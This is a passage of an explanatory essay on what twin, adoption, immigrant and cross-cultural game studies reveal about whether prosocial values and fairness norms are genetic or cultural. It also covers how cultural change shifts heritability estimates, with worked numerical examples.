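Questionnaires cover many occasions instead of one, and they usually give higher heritabilities. Kleppesto and colleagues asked Norwegian twins in their sixties about altruism and trust as well as authoritarianism. The best-fitting model included a shared-environment effect for authoritarianism but not for altruism or trust. However, the altruism scale has only five questions, such as how often a person has given blood or given money to a stranger, and the answers correlate only weakly with one another (an internal consistency of 0.42, where 1 is perfect).

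*Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* (Eftedal, Kleppestø and colleagues, 2022) studied how strongly 610 pairs from the same group of Norwegian twins react to injustice as victims, observers, beneficiaries and perpetrators. It identified two underlying traits. People high in "principled" sensitivity react to injustice whoever suffers it, while people high in "opportunistic" sensitivity notice injustice when they are its victims but are less likely to see themselves as its perpetrators. Heritability was 45 percent for principled sensitivity and 69 percent for opportunistic sensitivity. These estimates are so high partly because the traits are statistical factors, which capture what a person's answers have in common and so leave out much of the random error in each answer.

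The questionnaire measures how much injustice bothers people, but respondents decide for themselves what is unjust. One item is about anger when others are "undeservingly better off than me". A Norwegian might feel this about a brother who inherited the whole family farm, while someone from a society where eldest sons always inherit might think the brother deserved it. Both could score the same on sensitivity to injustice while having different ideas of justice.

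The largest study of children is Knafo and Plomin's *Prosocial behavior from early to middle childhood* (2006), which followed more than 9,000 pairs of British twins. Parents rated how helpful and considerate their children were at ages two, three, four and seven. Between two and seven, the genetic share rose from 32 to 61 percent and the shared environment fell from 47 to 3 percent. Some of the early shared-environment effect may come only from the ratings, because a parent who sees little difference between two toddlers will rate them similarly. Siblings' lives may also diverge as they make their own friends and start school.

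Children could be learning more and more from adults while C goes down, if nearly all British parents and teachers are about equally insistent that children take turns and say sorry. A seven-year-old has had five more years of this than a two-year-old. The fall in C therefore doesn't show that the influence of upbringing wears off.

The decline in C may not be steady either. *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* (Garcia, Lundström and colleagues, 2013) found moderate genetic effects and some influence of the shared environment on cooperativeness at age 15. Earlier studies had found a small influence of the shared environment on such character traits in young adults and none in older ones. Some of the difference between the British and Swedish results could arise because the British parents rated their children, whereas the Swedish teenagers described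 themselves.

Garcia and colleagues also compared the Swedish twins with other Swedish adolescents. The twins had an average cooperativeness score of 18.4, against 16.4 and 16.8 in two samples from the general population, a gap of about half a standard deviation. Growing up with a twin may make people more cooperative, or cooperative teenagers may be more likely to return a questionnaire (only 48 percent did). We cannot tell which from the twin correlations, because a difference between all the twins and everyone else adds nothing to the variance among the twins.

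### The same games in small-scale societies

For years, nearly all the people who played these games in laboratories were students in industrialised countries, and the results looked much the same everywhere. The similarity could have reflected human nature or something industrialised countries have in common. To find out which, researchers needed to run the games with people who had grown up in very different societies.

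The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues did this in fifteen small-scale societies and published the results in *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (2005). People in every society behaved as if they cared about more than money. But the average offer in the ultimatum game ranged from about a quarter of the sum among the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon, to well over half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga accepted nearly every offer, however low, while responders among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea often refused offers of more than half.

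Many of these choices fit how people live. Machiguenga families traditionally produce most of what they need and seldom cooperate with people outside the family. In Lamalera, a whale hunt takes a crew, and the village has detailed rules for dividing the catch. In much of New Guinea, accepting a large gift puts a person under an obligation to the giver, so people have good reason to refuse one. The Orma, herders in Kenya, recognised the public goods game as a version of *harambee*, their custom of collecting money for a village project such as a school.

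Two features of a society predicted how much its members offered: how much they relied on markets, and how much they gained in everyday life from cooperating with people outside their families. Individual characteristics such as age, sex and wealth did not consistently predict offers.

Henrich and colleagues ran a second project, again in fifteen populations but with more uniform procedures, and reported it in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010). Average gifts in the dictator game ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, to nearly half in rural Missouri. People gave more in communities that bought a larger share of their food. Members of a world religion (Christianity or Islam) also gave more, though not in every game. In the fitted model, gifts are about 23 percentage points higher in a community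 that buys all its food and has a world religion than in one that buys none and has a local religion. People in larger communities were more willing to punish low offers.

Fifteen societies is a small sample, and a correlation cannot establish whether markets or fairness came first. Trading with strangers may teach people to treat them fairly, or markets may grow more easily where people already do. In both cases, how people divide money is related to something about their society beyond its members' personal characteristics.

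### When children begin to differ

If people learn how generous to be from those around them, young children in different societies should behave more alike than adults do. House, Silk and colleagues tested this in *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies* (2013) with 326 children and 120 adults from six societies, including foragers, herders and city dwellers. In one game, children could take two rewards for themselves, or take one and give one to another child. Young children in all six societies became less generous as they approached middle childhood. After that, their choices diverged between societies and moved towards those of local adults. In another game, children could be generous without giving up a reward, and generosity rose steadily with age and varied little between societies.

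In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) studied 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair could accept or reject an unequal division of sweets, and rejecting it meant that neither child got any. By middle childhood, children in all seven societies were rejecting divisions that gave the other child more. Only those in Canada, Uganda and the United States also rejected divisions that gave themselves more, and they did so only at later ages.

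Children everywhere come to dislike being treated unfairly, but whether they give up sweets to avoid treating someone else unfairly depends on where they grow up. This difference appears late, which fits with learning but doesn't prove it, since genetic effects can also appear late, as they do at puberty. Genes alone would not readily explain why children in each place come to behave more like the adults around them. To settle the matter, researchers would have to study children who grow up in one society with biological parents from another.

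### What each kind of study explains

When Wallace and colleagues published their twin study, Cesarini told MIT News (2007) that genes seemed to matter much more than upbringing as a "source of variation in how people play the game". This fits their data as an explanation of why some Swedes refuse offers that other Swedes accept, but it does not explain why Swedes as a group refuse offers that the Machiguenga would accept. The researchers knew this and wrote, in a passage quoted in *The Ultimatum Game*, that "heritability measures the genetically determined variation around some average behavior".

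Benjamin and colleagues and Hiraishi and colleagues both begin their models with a term for that average. This term, the population mean (*m* in the obedience example), is not included in the split between A, C and E.

In the Tokyo experiment, the twins contributed 2.4 points on average when they imagined that the other players had contributed 1 point each, and 9.7 when they imagined that the others had contributed all 20. Their genes and upbringing were the same in both cases, so the fourfold difference came from what they imagined others were doing. About one in six did not adjust their contributions at all, and the heritability estimates describe differences of this kind between people.

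If genes affect how quickly responders learn a new standard of fairness, identical twins will resemble each other in how far they have adopted it, and this resemblance will count towards A even though the standard itself comes from other people. Quick learners would come to expect large offers where proposers are generous and to accept small ones where they are not, so the same gene variants could make people more demanding in one society and less demanding in another. Norms can push responders either way. The review *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders* lists one study in which people refused unfair offers because they valued fairness highly and another in which people accepted them out of regard for an existing norm.

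Benjamin and colleagues think that heritability estimates are still useful to economists, because high estimates count against the view that people are blank slates, which implies that people with different genes should not differ systematically in their preferences. This is right, and it also counts against the claim that experience explains all the differences between Swedes. But even if genes make some Swedes more generous than others, Swedes may still have learned most of what they regard as a fair offer.

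### Are the differences between societies cultural?

Twin studies do not explain the gap between societies, but this does not show that culture does. Perhaps people in some places misunderstood the games. Henrich and colleagues guarded against this by teaching participants individually and excluding those who could not answer test questions. Confusion also seems unlikely to produce patterns that differ so much and make sense locally, such as accepting every offer in one place and refusing generous offers in another.

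A study of university students gives further reason to doubt that misunderstanding is the main cause. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had students in sixteen cities play a public goods game in which they could pay to reduce each other's earnings. In cities such as Boston and Copenhagen, players mostly punished those who contributed little. In others, including Athens and Muscat, they also punished generous players, sometimes so much that punishment no longer increased cooperation. All these players were educated and used to exams and money, but they played very differently. Punishment of generous players was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law.

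The same sum means more to a poor person, so researchers usually set the stakes in proportion to local wages. In Henrich's projects, richer individuals did not consistently play differently from their poorer neighbours. In *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* (1999), Lisa Cameron had Indonesian players play for up to three times their average monthly spending. Proposers did not offer a smaller share when the stakes were higher, but responders were more willing to accept a given share. Differences in stakes could therefore explain some differences in refusals, but they are a poor explanation for the differences in offers.

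Ecology is harder to rule out as an explanation. *Demography and ecology drive variation in cooperation across human populations* (Lamba and Mace, 2011) argues that earlier studies couldn't separate a society's culture from its local conditions because they had usually sampled only one community per society. Lamba and Mace ran a public goods game in 16 villages of one people, the Pahari Korwa of central India. Contributions differed about as much between these villages as they had between entire societies in earlier work, and demographic factors explained part of the variation.

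This is a serious problem for anyone who treats one village's average as a measurement of a people's culture. It is less of a problem for the idea that people learn norms from their neighbours, because villages can have their own norms, and a norm may itself be a response to local conditions. The whale hunters of Lamalera cooperate partly because there are whales offshore, but each generation has to learn the rules for dividing a whale. We cannot tell from the games alone how much of the variation comes from rules learned from others and how much from individuals working out for themselves how best to act in their surroundings.

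The remaining candidate is genetic differences between societies, and we can calculate how large these would have to be. Suppose that gifts in the dictator game have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points within each of two societies, and that 25 percent of the variance is genetic. The total variance is then 400 and the genetic variance is 100, so the genetic standard deviation is 10 points. If a gap of 20 points between the two averages were entirely genetic, and the genes had the same effects in both places, the averages would be two genetic standard deviations apart. Only about 2 percent of people in the less generous society would have a genetic tendency to give at least as strong as that of the average person in the other.

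A genetic explanation of the differences between societies is mathematically possible, but, as with differences in values, it would probably require natural selection to have made the relevant genetic variants more common in some societies than in others. In an explanation of what heritability does and does not mean, Cambridge University Press says there is no general evidence that genetic differences between groups cause differences in behaviour. A genetic explanation would also have to account for the Pahari Korwa, whose villages differ from each other as much as whole societies do, and for averages that vary with markets and community size.

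### Norms that nearly every society has

Despite this variation, societies agree a good deal about what is moral. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral judgments of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting others' property. They found 962 judgments, and in 961 of them people regarded the behaviour as good. The exception came from the Chuuk islands in Micronesia, where stealing openly could earn admiration. The records do not mention every behaviour in every society, and ethnographers may be more likely to write down rules they recognise. Even so, this much agreement would be surprising if moral norms were arbitrary.

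Such agreement does not show that the norms are innate. People in every known society use fire, but they learn how to light one from others, and every society has kept the skill because fire is so useful. Returning favours could be universal for the same reason. As with benevolence, societies that failed to teach it may not have lasted long enough for anthropologists to study them. Some norms may also be very old inventions that people carried with them as they spread around the world, changing the details along the way.

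Universality is still some evidence for innateness, because an innate norm would be found nearly everywhere and a learned one might not be. The evidence is weaker the more likely it is that all societies would learn the norm anyway. If a norm with no obvious use appeared everywhere, innateness would be a good guess. But cooperation is useful in any society, so the universality of cooperative norms is only weak evidence that they are innate.

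Behaviour that appears before children have had much chance to learn it would be better evidence. Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, found that 18-month-olds readily pick up things an adult has dropped, and that young chimpanzees sometimes do too. This suggests that some willingness to help does not depend on moral teaching. The evidence from younger infants is weaker. In a well-known 2007 experiment, nearly all infants of six and ten months reached for a puppet that had helped another climb a hill rather than one that had got in its way. When dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment with more than 500 infants, only about half chose the helper, as expected by chance.

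Children may also share an aptitude for learning norms, whatever those norms are. House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020), in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, compared eight societies. Adults' generosity matched what other members of their society judged to be right. When the researchers told children that a particular choice was right, the children's readiness to follow this new norm developed in much the same way across societies. It increased in middle childhood, at the same time as their generosity began to differ between societies. If this readiness is innate, a trait that people everywhere share helps to explain why they end up with different values.

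## Adoption within one country and across cultures

Some adopted children grow up in one society but were born to parents from another. Most adoption research, though, compares adopted children with each other or with their parents, so it does not show how much of a difference between two societies is learned.

Researchers have long regarded adoption studies as a gold standard for explaining why children resemble their parents, according to *The estimation of environmental and genetic parental influences*. The method assumes that agencies don't match children with adoptive parents who are like the biological ones, and that the biological parents did not influence the child between birth and adoption. If both assumptions hold, adoption separates the influence of the biological parents from that of the adoptive parents, but a child adopted within one country still grows up with the schools,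 laws and television that both sets of parents share.

### Political attitudes in adoptive families

The most useful adoption study of attitudes comes from Minnesota. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes in Adoptive and Biological Families* (Willoughby et al., 2021) compared parents with their grown-up children in 394 families. The children were over 30, so the study could test whether parents still influence people's politics long after they leave home. Most earlier evidence concerned younger people. For example, Willoughby and colleagues describe a 2002 study in which Abrahamson and others looked at children aged 12 to 15 and found that parents influenced both conservatism and religiousness through the environment.

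The method relies on subtraction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that parents and children correlate at 0.45 in biological families and 0.20 in adoptive ones. Adoptive parents can only have produced the 0.20 through upbringing. If upbringing has the same effect in biological families, the remaining 0.25 comes from genes.

Willoughby and colleagues found strong correlations between parents' and children's attitudes in both adoptive and biological families. For most of the seven attitudes they studied, both parents passed on their views partly through genes and partly through the environment. Genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism, while the environment parents provided had its largest effects on egalitarianism and political orientation.

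This is consistent with the small shared-environment estimates (C) from many twin studies, because a small C is compatible with a good deal of parental influence. Suppose the average attitude of two adoptive parents correlates at 0.30 with that of each child they adopt, and that nothing else makes the children alike. Two adopted siblings will then correlate at only 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, because their similarity depends on the parents influencing both of them, so C is 9 percent. If heritability (A) is 40 percent, genes alone would make a biological child correlate with the parents' average at about 0.28. Genes and upbringing would then contribute about equally to the resemblance between parents and children, although A is more than four times as large as C. Byrnes warns about this and suggests comparing A with the square root of C when asking why children resemble their parents.

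### Voting in Sweden and Minnesota

Swedish records allow a more direct test, because they link adoptees to their biological parents as well as their adoptive ones. Cesarini, Johannesson and Oskarsson (2014) used these records to study voter turnout among adoptees aged about 40 in *Prebirth Factors, Postbirth Factors, and Voting*. Adoption had cut all formal ties to the biological parents, and most of the adoptees knew nothing about those parents. Even so, adoptees were more likely to vote if their biological parents voted. They were also more likely to vote if their adoptive parents did, and the two effects were about the same size.

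The adoptive home mattered more for adoptees whose biological mothers did not vote. This is the kind of interaction Lewontin worried about. Perhaps people already inclined to vote have less to gain from a home where everyone votes.

Later Swedish work by Sven Oskarsson and others covered three elections and estimated that upbringing had about twice the effect of factors before birth, which include the womb as well as genes. Upbringing mattered most for voters aged 18, and factors before birth mattered most for those aged 50. The pattern is similar for people who run for office. Dolan (2018) reports in *New study finds evidence that political ambition can be genetically inherited* that having a parent who had been a candidate doubled the likelihood of becoming one. Biological and adoptive parents had roughly equal effects.

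Political scientists have also asked Minnesota families like those in the attitude study how often they voted. Neither upbringing nor factors before birth had a statistically significant effect on turnout. Only factors before birth had a statistically significant effect on the belief that every citizen has a duty to stay informed and vote. The sample was too small for firm conclusions, and people reported their own voting, whereas the Swedish researchers had official records.

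All these results concern who votes and who doesn't. More than four in five Swedes vote in a typical national election. Sweden registers its voters automatically and holds elections on a Sunday, and its schools teach children that voting is what citizens do. Biological and adoptive families live under the same arrangements, so the arrangements cannot explain why one adoptee votes and another doesn't, even if they are the main reason turnout is so high.

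### Range restriction

Adoption agencies often turn down applicants who lack financial security, good mental health or a stable marriage, as *An examination of early socioeconomic status and neighborhood disadvantage* notes. This screening makes adoptive homes more alike, which researchers call range restriction, so differences between the homes can explain less of the variation between children.

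Stoolmiller (1999), in *Implications of the restricted range of family environments for estimates of heritability*, argued that adoption studies cover a severely restricted range of homes. Data from two such studies suggested that the variance of family environments was about 67 percent smaller among adoptive families than in the population, roughly as if the studies had included only the better half of homes. Stoolmiller calculated that this restriction would reduce the share of variance explained by the shared environment by a factor of 2 to 2.5. After correction, the shared environment could account for as much as half of the variance in IQ.

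Suppose scores for some attitude have a variance of 100 in the whole population, of which 20 comes from differences between homes, 40 from genes and 40 from the non-shared environment. The table shows what an adoption study would find if the homes differed less but affected children as before.

| | All homes | Home variance down 18% | Home variance down 67% | All homes alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
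| Variance from homes | 20 | 16.4 | 6.6 | 0 |
| Variance from genes | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Variance from non-shared environment | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 96.4 | 86.6 | 80 |
| A | 40% | 41% | 46% | 50% |
| C | 20% | 17% | 8% | 0% |

With Stoolmiller's figure of 67 percent, C falls from 20 to 8 percent, and the genetic share rises from 40 to 46 percent although the genetic variance is unchanged. Someone who compared A and C in this sample would conclude that genes matter about six times as much as homes, when the ratio in the population is two to one.

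Stoolmiller's estimate was probably too high, at least for Minnesota. It had to rest mostly on comparisons between adoptive families and published norms from other samples. In Colorado, for instance, scores on a standard measure of the home varied only about 30 percent as much among adoptive families as in the test's manual, but the two groups of families had been recruited differently. Researchers in Minnesota later recruited 409 adoptive and 208 biological families by similar methods. The adoptive parents varied 41 percent less than the parents in biological families in antisocial behaviour and addiction, but only 18 percent less in socioeconomic status, and there was little sign that the emotional climate of the home varied less. Adjusting for the reduced variation did not change the correlations between adoptive siblings for delinquency, drug use or IQ.

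This is good evidence that screening does not explain why adoptive siblings are so unlike each other in those respects. Correcting for screening also makes little difference when the correlation is close to zero. Even if screening had removed two thirds of the variance between homes, a correlation of 0.02 would rise only to about 0.06. But the Minnesota researchers did not test attitudes, and we cannot learn from agencies' criteria how widely adoptive parents differ in what they teach about authority or God.

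### What virtually every home provides

In the last column of the table, all homes are alike and C is zero, yet homes affect children as much as before. Byrnes argues that, for child-rearing in general, something that happens to virtually everybody in a population, or to virtually nobody, can have a large effect while C stays near zero. Parents can learn from adoption studies about choices that are common but far from universal, such as whether to limit screen time.

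Byrnes suggests growing up with David Burns as an example of an experience almost nobody has. Burns is a therapist who says he can usually cure stubborn depression in one two-hour session. A child of such a father might learn to manage emotions well enough to avoid depression for life, but such fathers are too rare to affect the results of any adoption study.

Correcting for range restriction solves only part of this problem. Stoolmiller's method scales an estimate up from adoptive homes to the full range of homes in the population. If parents in every home teach children to respect property, that lesson doesn't vary between homes, so the method has no variation to scale up. Byrnes adds that adoption studies tend to stay within one class as well as one country, and that adoption has larger effects when children move to a different class or country.

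Comparing averages can uncover effects that correlations miss. Stoolmiller's article began by noting that studies comparing the average IQ or antisocial behaviour of groups of children suggest that homes matter a great deal, while studies correlating family members suggest that homes hardly matter. Screening adoptive families can produce both results, since uniformly good homes may improve the average without making adopted siblings more alike than adoptees from different homes.

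*Home environment conditions during childhood and psychosocial outcomes across three generations* compared Swedish adoptees with their full siblings and maternal half-siblings who were not adopted. The adoptees had fewer criminal convictions and more education on average, and scored higher on intelligence tests. The adoptees' children also tended to do better than their cousins. Selection may account for some of the gap, since parents with a difficult older child might give up an easier younger one. The study didn't measure values, but the same comparison would work for them. It would detect only the effects of differences between the biological and adoptive homes, so it would miss the effects of the Swedish culture that both homes share.

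### Children adopted from abroad

Adoption across borders changes a child's environment much more than adoption within one country. If couples in Belmont, the society that insists on obedience, adopted newborns from Arden, the adoptees would grow up to score 70 on average, like other Belmonters, because the two societies have the same mix of genes. Their biological siblings in Arden would average 30. Differences between homes within Belmont have no effect, so two unrelated adoptees in the same home would correlate at zero. An adoptee and a full sibling in Arden would correlate at 0.25 if researchers measured each score from the average of that person's own group. A standard analysis would give a heritability of 50 percent and a C of zero. Both figures would be correct, but neither would include the 40 points that the move added to each child's score.

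The adoptees in the Minnesota project mostly came from abroad, and agencies placed them with their new families at an average age of 4.7 months. Many therefore left their birth country as babies and grew up as Americans. But the research compares them with other people in Minnesota, so it cannot show whether growing up there made all of them more individualistic.

The same applies to a 2025 study of Norwegian school tests by Eftedal and others, which Gusev discusses in *We still do not understand family resemblance*. The national register identifies only adoptees who were born abroad. On the tests, adoptive siblings correlated at 0.15 and adoptive first cousins at 0.045. Gusev calculates that if parents were the only route of influence, the sibling correlation would imply a cousin correlation of only about 0.014, and infers that the wider family matters too. This is a useful finding about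 differences between Norwegian families, but it does not show how much the adoptees' scores would have changed if they had grown up in their countries of birth.

To learn about culture, researchers would need to compare adoptees' average values with the averages in both countries, but research on international adoptees has mostly focused on intelligence, schooling and mental health. Such comparisons do show a change in IQ. Byrnes notes that adoption from a very poor country to a rich one raises a child's adult IQ. Better nutrition may explain some of this, so the gain isn't necessarily cultural.

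A study of values would face other difficulties. Parents who give up a child may differ from their compatriots, and couples who adopt from abroad may be unusual too. The second problem can be partly solved where adoptive parents also have biological children, as in 124 of the Minnesota families. If adoptees from a country where people value obedience were, on average, no more obedient than the biological children of the same parents, that would be strong evidence against a genetic explanation for the difference between the countries. A remaining gap would be harder to interpret, because older adoptees have already learned something from their first country, people may treat a child who looks foreign differently, and many parents try to teach adopted children about the culture they came from.

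### Identical twins in Korea and the United States

If identical twins grow up in different countries, genetic differences cannot explain how they differ. The psychologists Nancy Segal and Yoon-Mi Hur studied one such pair (Dolan, 2022, *Psychologists found a "striking" difference in intelligence after examining twins raised apart*). The sisters were born in Seoul in 1974. When they were two, one got lost in a market, and an American couple eventually adopted her. According to The Jerusalem Post, she did not know she had siblings until she took a DNA test and the testing company directed her to a South Korean programme that reunites families.

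The sisters had similar personalities. Freethink describes both as hard-working, well organised and keen to achieve. But their values differed as one would expect from where they grew up. The sister in the United States had a more individualist outlook and the one in Korea had more collectivist values, according to NextShark's *Identical twins raised apart in Korea and US have similar personality traits*.

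Journalists focused more on the 16-point IQ gap in favour of the Korean sister. Earlier studies of identical twins raised apart had found an average difference of no more than seven points. The American sister had suffered three concussions, which may have affected her score.

One pair of twins is very weak evidence about culture, even when they differ in the expected direction. Identical twins who grow up together often differ in their values too. If they correlate at 0.40 on a value, within the range that researchers have found among children, the average difference between them is almost 0.9 standard deviations. Even if countries had no effect, one of the sisters would probably have been noticeably more individualist, and half the time it would have been the American. The Korean sister's home was also more supportive and close-knit, so we cannot say whether the country or the home caused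 the difference between them.

If the averages in two countries are one standard deviation apart for cultural reasons, a study of about a dozen pairs of twins separated between them would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap. With that many pairs, differences between individual families would also partly cancel out, unless the families that adopt from abroad all differ from other families in the same way. But separated twins are rare, especially those raised on different continents.

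### Children of immigrants

Immigrants are far more numerous than adoptees, and many surveys already ask about their values. But parents who migrate with their children, or have them after arriving, pass on their genes and also bring much of their culture with them. Economists have still learned a good deal by comparing immigrants from different places who live in the same country. They face the same laws and labour market, so differences between them must come from something they or their parents brought, or from how others treat them.

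In 2009 Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli studied American-born women whose parents were immigrants. Women whose families came from countries where more women had jobs tended to work more, and those whose families came from countries with higher birth rates tended to have more children. In 2011 Erzo Luttmer and Monica Singhal used European surveys to show that immigrants from countries where people strongly favoured redistributing income were more likely to favour it in their new country. The effect was as large as that of household income, weaker among people who had assimilated more, and still strong among immigrants' children.

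Both papers treat these differences as cultural. That is plausible, but it isn't proved by immigrants' children keeping some of their parents' values, because a genetic difference between the countries of origin would persist too. A change in values between generations is easier to interpret. Suppose that families move from Belmont, where the average score is 70, to Arden, where it is 30, and that their children grow up in Arden and score 45 on average. If the parents were typical Belmonters, the children would have scored about 70 had they grown up in Belmont. So at least 25 of the 40 points between the two societies depend on where children grow up. The other 15 could come from genes or from what their parents still teach at home.

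The estimate is too high if people who leave Belmont are less obedient than those who stay. Researchers can check this by surveying the parents' generation, though parents' values may also have changed since they arrived.

Francesco Giavazzi and others followed this process over more generations, using surveys of Americans whose ancestors came from Europe. Attitudes to cooperation, redistribution and children's independence moved towards the American norm fairly quickly. Political orientation, personal religious beliefs and some family values changed much more slowly. Values also looked more persistent when the researchers stopped at immigrants' children than when they included later generations. Intermarriage, which mixes genes as well as customs, may have contributed to these changes, but it cannot easily explain why some values changed so much faster than others, because it would affect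 every attitude in the same families.

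## How heritability changes when a culture changes

Immigrants' descendants take on new values by growing up in another society. A society's own values can also change within a few decades, while its gene pool stays almost the same. Heritability can rise or fall a good deal in that time. In *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2022) tried to work out when it should rise and when it should fall. They study cultural evolution, the process by which beliefs, skills and technologies arise, spread and disappear as people learn from one another. They think that much of the environment, which behaviour geneticists usually take as given, changes in ways researchers can predict.

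### Skin cancer and sunscreen

Pale skin burns easily, so genes for pigmentation affect the risk of skin cancer. How much those genes matter depends on how strong the sun is and how people protect themselves from it. Uchiyama and colleagues imagine Rio and London, each with and without sunscreen. The genes make the most difference in Rio without sunscreen and the least in London with it.

A cultural practice masks genetic differences when it does what a gene would otherwise do, so it matters less which version of the gene a person has. Practices can also unmask genetic differences. For example, tanning salons expose customers to ultraviolet light even in cloudy countries, and the palest customers are harmed most.

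The heritability of skin cancer therefore has no single value. Uchiyama and colleagues expect it to be highest where people vary widely in skin colour, have similar habits and live under a strong sun. It also depends on which habits people share, because pigmentation genes matter far more where nobody uses sunscreen than where everybody does.

People want to avoid skin cancer, so hats, shade and better treatments should spread over time and lower its heritability. They should spread furthest where the danger is greatest, as in Australia, which has long campaigned for people to cover up. Fashion can have the opposite effect, as it did when tans became attractive in the 1920s. Uchiyama and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether the heritability of skin cancer has changed as they predict.

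### A practice spreads

A practice can also change heritability without changing the effects of genes, by making people's environments more or less alike. Suppose a movement for obedience starts in Arden, where the average score is 30 and the genetic and environmental variances are 50 each. Everyone who joins scores 20 points higher than before, and joining is unrelated to a person's genes. When a fraction p of Ardeners have joined, the difference between members and non-members adds p(1 − p) × 20² to the environmental variance.

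| Ardeners who have joined | Average score | Genetic variance | Environmental variance | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 10% | 32 | 50 | 86 | 37% |
| 50% | 40 | 50 | 150 | 25% |
| 90% | 48 | 50 | 86 | 37% |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |

As membership grows from half of Arden to all of it, the environmental variance falls from 150 to 50 and heritability rises from 25 to 50 percent. This happens because the remaining Ardeners have learned to believe in obedience, but a researcher who saw only the two percentages might think the belief had become more genetic. Heritability is 50 percent both before the movement starts and after everyone has joined, although the average Ardener has become 20 points more obedient for purely cultural reasons.

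Uchiyama and colleagues predict this dip and recovery in heritability for innovations in general. A new idea makes people less alike while only some of them have it, and more alike again as the rest adopt it. It spreads because people copy the majority, imitate those who are doing well, and punish those who break norms.

Their model describes cultural conditions by the best and the worst that anyone in the society experiences. Innovation raises the best and diffusion raises the worst. If conditions are spread evenly between the two, the cultural variance is

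(best − worst)² / 12

Suppose schools add between 40 and 60 points to a child's reading score, spread evenly across that range. The cultural variance is 20²/12, or about 33. If the schools improve until they add between 70 and 90 points, the variance is still about 33, so heritability does not change even though every child reads better. When Uchiyama and colleagues let the best and worst conditions improve over time, heritability swung widely but briefly in a society that innovated and spread its innovations quickly. The swings lasted much longer where innovations spread slowly. Heritability barely moved where people innovated slowly and copied each other quickly.

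Masking complicates the prediction. Suppose joining the movement also halved the number of points by which genes raise or lower a person's score. Once everyone had joined, the genetic variance would be a quarter of its old value, 12.5, and heritability would be 12.5/62.5, or 20 percent. If joining instead increased those effects by half, the genetic variance would be 112.5 and heritability 69 percent. The average score and the uniformity of the teaching would be the same in both cases.

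### Reading lessons and family size

Uchiyama and colleagues describe a study of reading and spelling scores by Stefan Samuelsson and others. In Australia, where schools teach reading from kindergarten, the heritability of the scores was 84 percent in kindergarten and 80 percent in first grade. In Sweden and Norway, where lessons start in first grade, it was 33 percent in kindergarten and 79 percent in first grade. Over that year in Sweden and Norway, the shared environment's part of the variance fell by almost as much as the genetic part rose.

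Before lessons began, how well Scandinavian children read depended largely on how much their parents had taught them. Once lessons began, they all had a teacher. Getting a year older is a poor explanation for the jump in heritability, since the Australian estimate did not rise. Although children learn to read from other people, the heritability estimate was highest once schools were teaching everyone to read.

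Family size is more closely tied to values than reading is. Daniel Briley, Paige Harden and Elliot Tucker-Drob reported a large rise in the heritability of fertility in the United States over the mid-twentieth century. Uchiyama and colleagues attributed the rise to new social values that made a wider range of choices acceptable, so people could act on their different dispositions. A rigid norm about childbearing, or a one-child policy, should lower heritability. The rise here came from people having more varied options, not from more uniform lessons as in the reading study.

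### Tolerance and divided societies

Uchiyama and colleagues expect culturally transmitted traits to be more heritable, on average, in societies that tolerate little deviation from their norms, because everyone there grows up with similar customs. If they are right, such traits will tend to look most genetic in the societies that do the most to make people alike. But strict norms can also mask genetic differences, as they may have done for family size, so heritability depends on which effect is larger. The theory is hard to test because researchers can use it to explain either a rise or a fall in heritability, unless they decide beforehand whether a norm masks genetic differences and how strongly.

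A society can also be diverse without being divided. It is divided to the extent that people learn mostly from members of their own group, such as a language group, a congregation or a social class. Uchiyama and colleagues expect Papua New Guinea, with 839 languages, to be much more divided than Austria. New practices spread slowly between divided groups, so the groups stay different and heritability in the whole population is lower, as it was when researchers pooled Arden with Belmont.

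Researchers who don't know where the cultural divisions are can also get the direction of an effect wrong. Within the United States and within France, people further north have less vitamin D, as expected from the weaker sunlight. Across Europe, however, people in northern countries have more. One likely reason is that they eat more oily fish and cod liver oil. In one experiment, three servings of a traditional Norwegian fish dish supplied 54 times the recommended daily dose. A researcher who compared Europeans at different latitudes without taking country into account might conclude that weak sunlight raises vitamin D.

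In a meta-analysis of American studies, IQ was 61 percent heritable in families two standard deviations above the average in social and economic status, but only 26 percent heritable in families two standard deviations below it. In western Europe and Australia, heritability hardly depended on class. Uchiyama and colleagues use the idea of division to explain this contrast. They suggest that poor American families differ more from one another, for example in the schools their children attend, than richer Americans or Europeans do. Another common explanation is that children in richer homes can more easily find surroundings that suit their talents, which magnifies small genetic differences, though it is not obvious why this would happen only in America.

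The two explanations lead to different predictions about poor countries. If wealth allows people to develop their talents, heritability should be low in those countries. Uchiyama and colleagues expect it to be high wherever schools and homes are all similarly poor. American and British studies of class differences have mixed results. Some find more variance from the shared environment in poorer families, which fits Uchiyama and colleagues' explanation, while others find less genetic variance, which fits the wealth explanation better.

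Better surroundings can also lower heritability. In mice, a measure of general learning ability was 55 percent heritable in ordinary surroundings and 15 percent in enriched ones, perhaps because complex surroundings give each mouse more chances to have experiences that others don't. Uchiyama and colleagues think that humans often show the opposite pattern because we copy one another's discoveries, which makes our experiences more alike again. This explanation is a guess, but researchers could check it by comparing more species.

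### Education before and after communism

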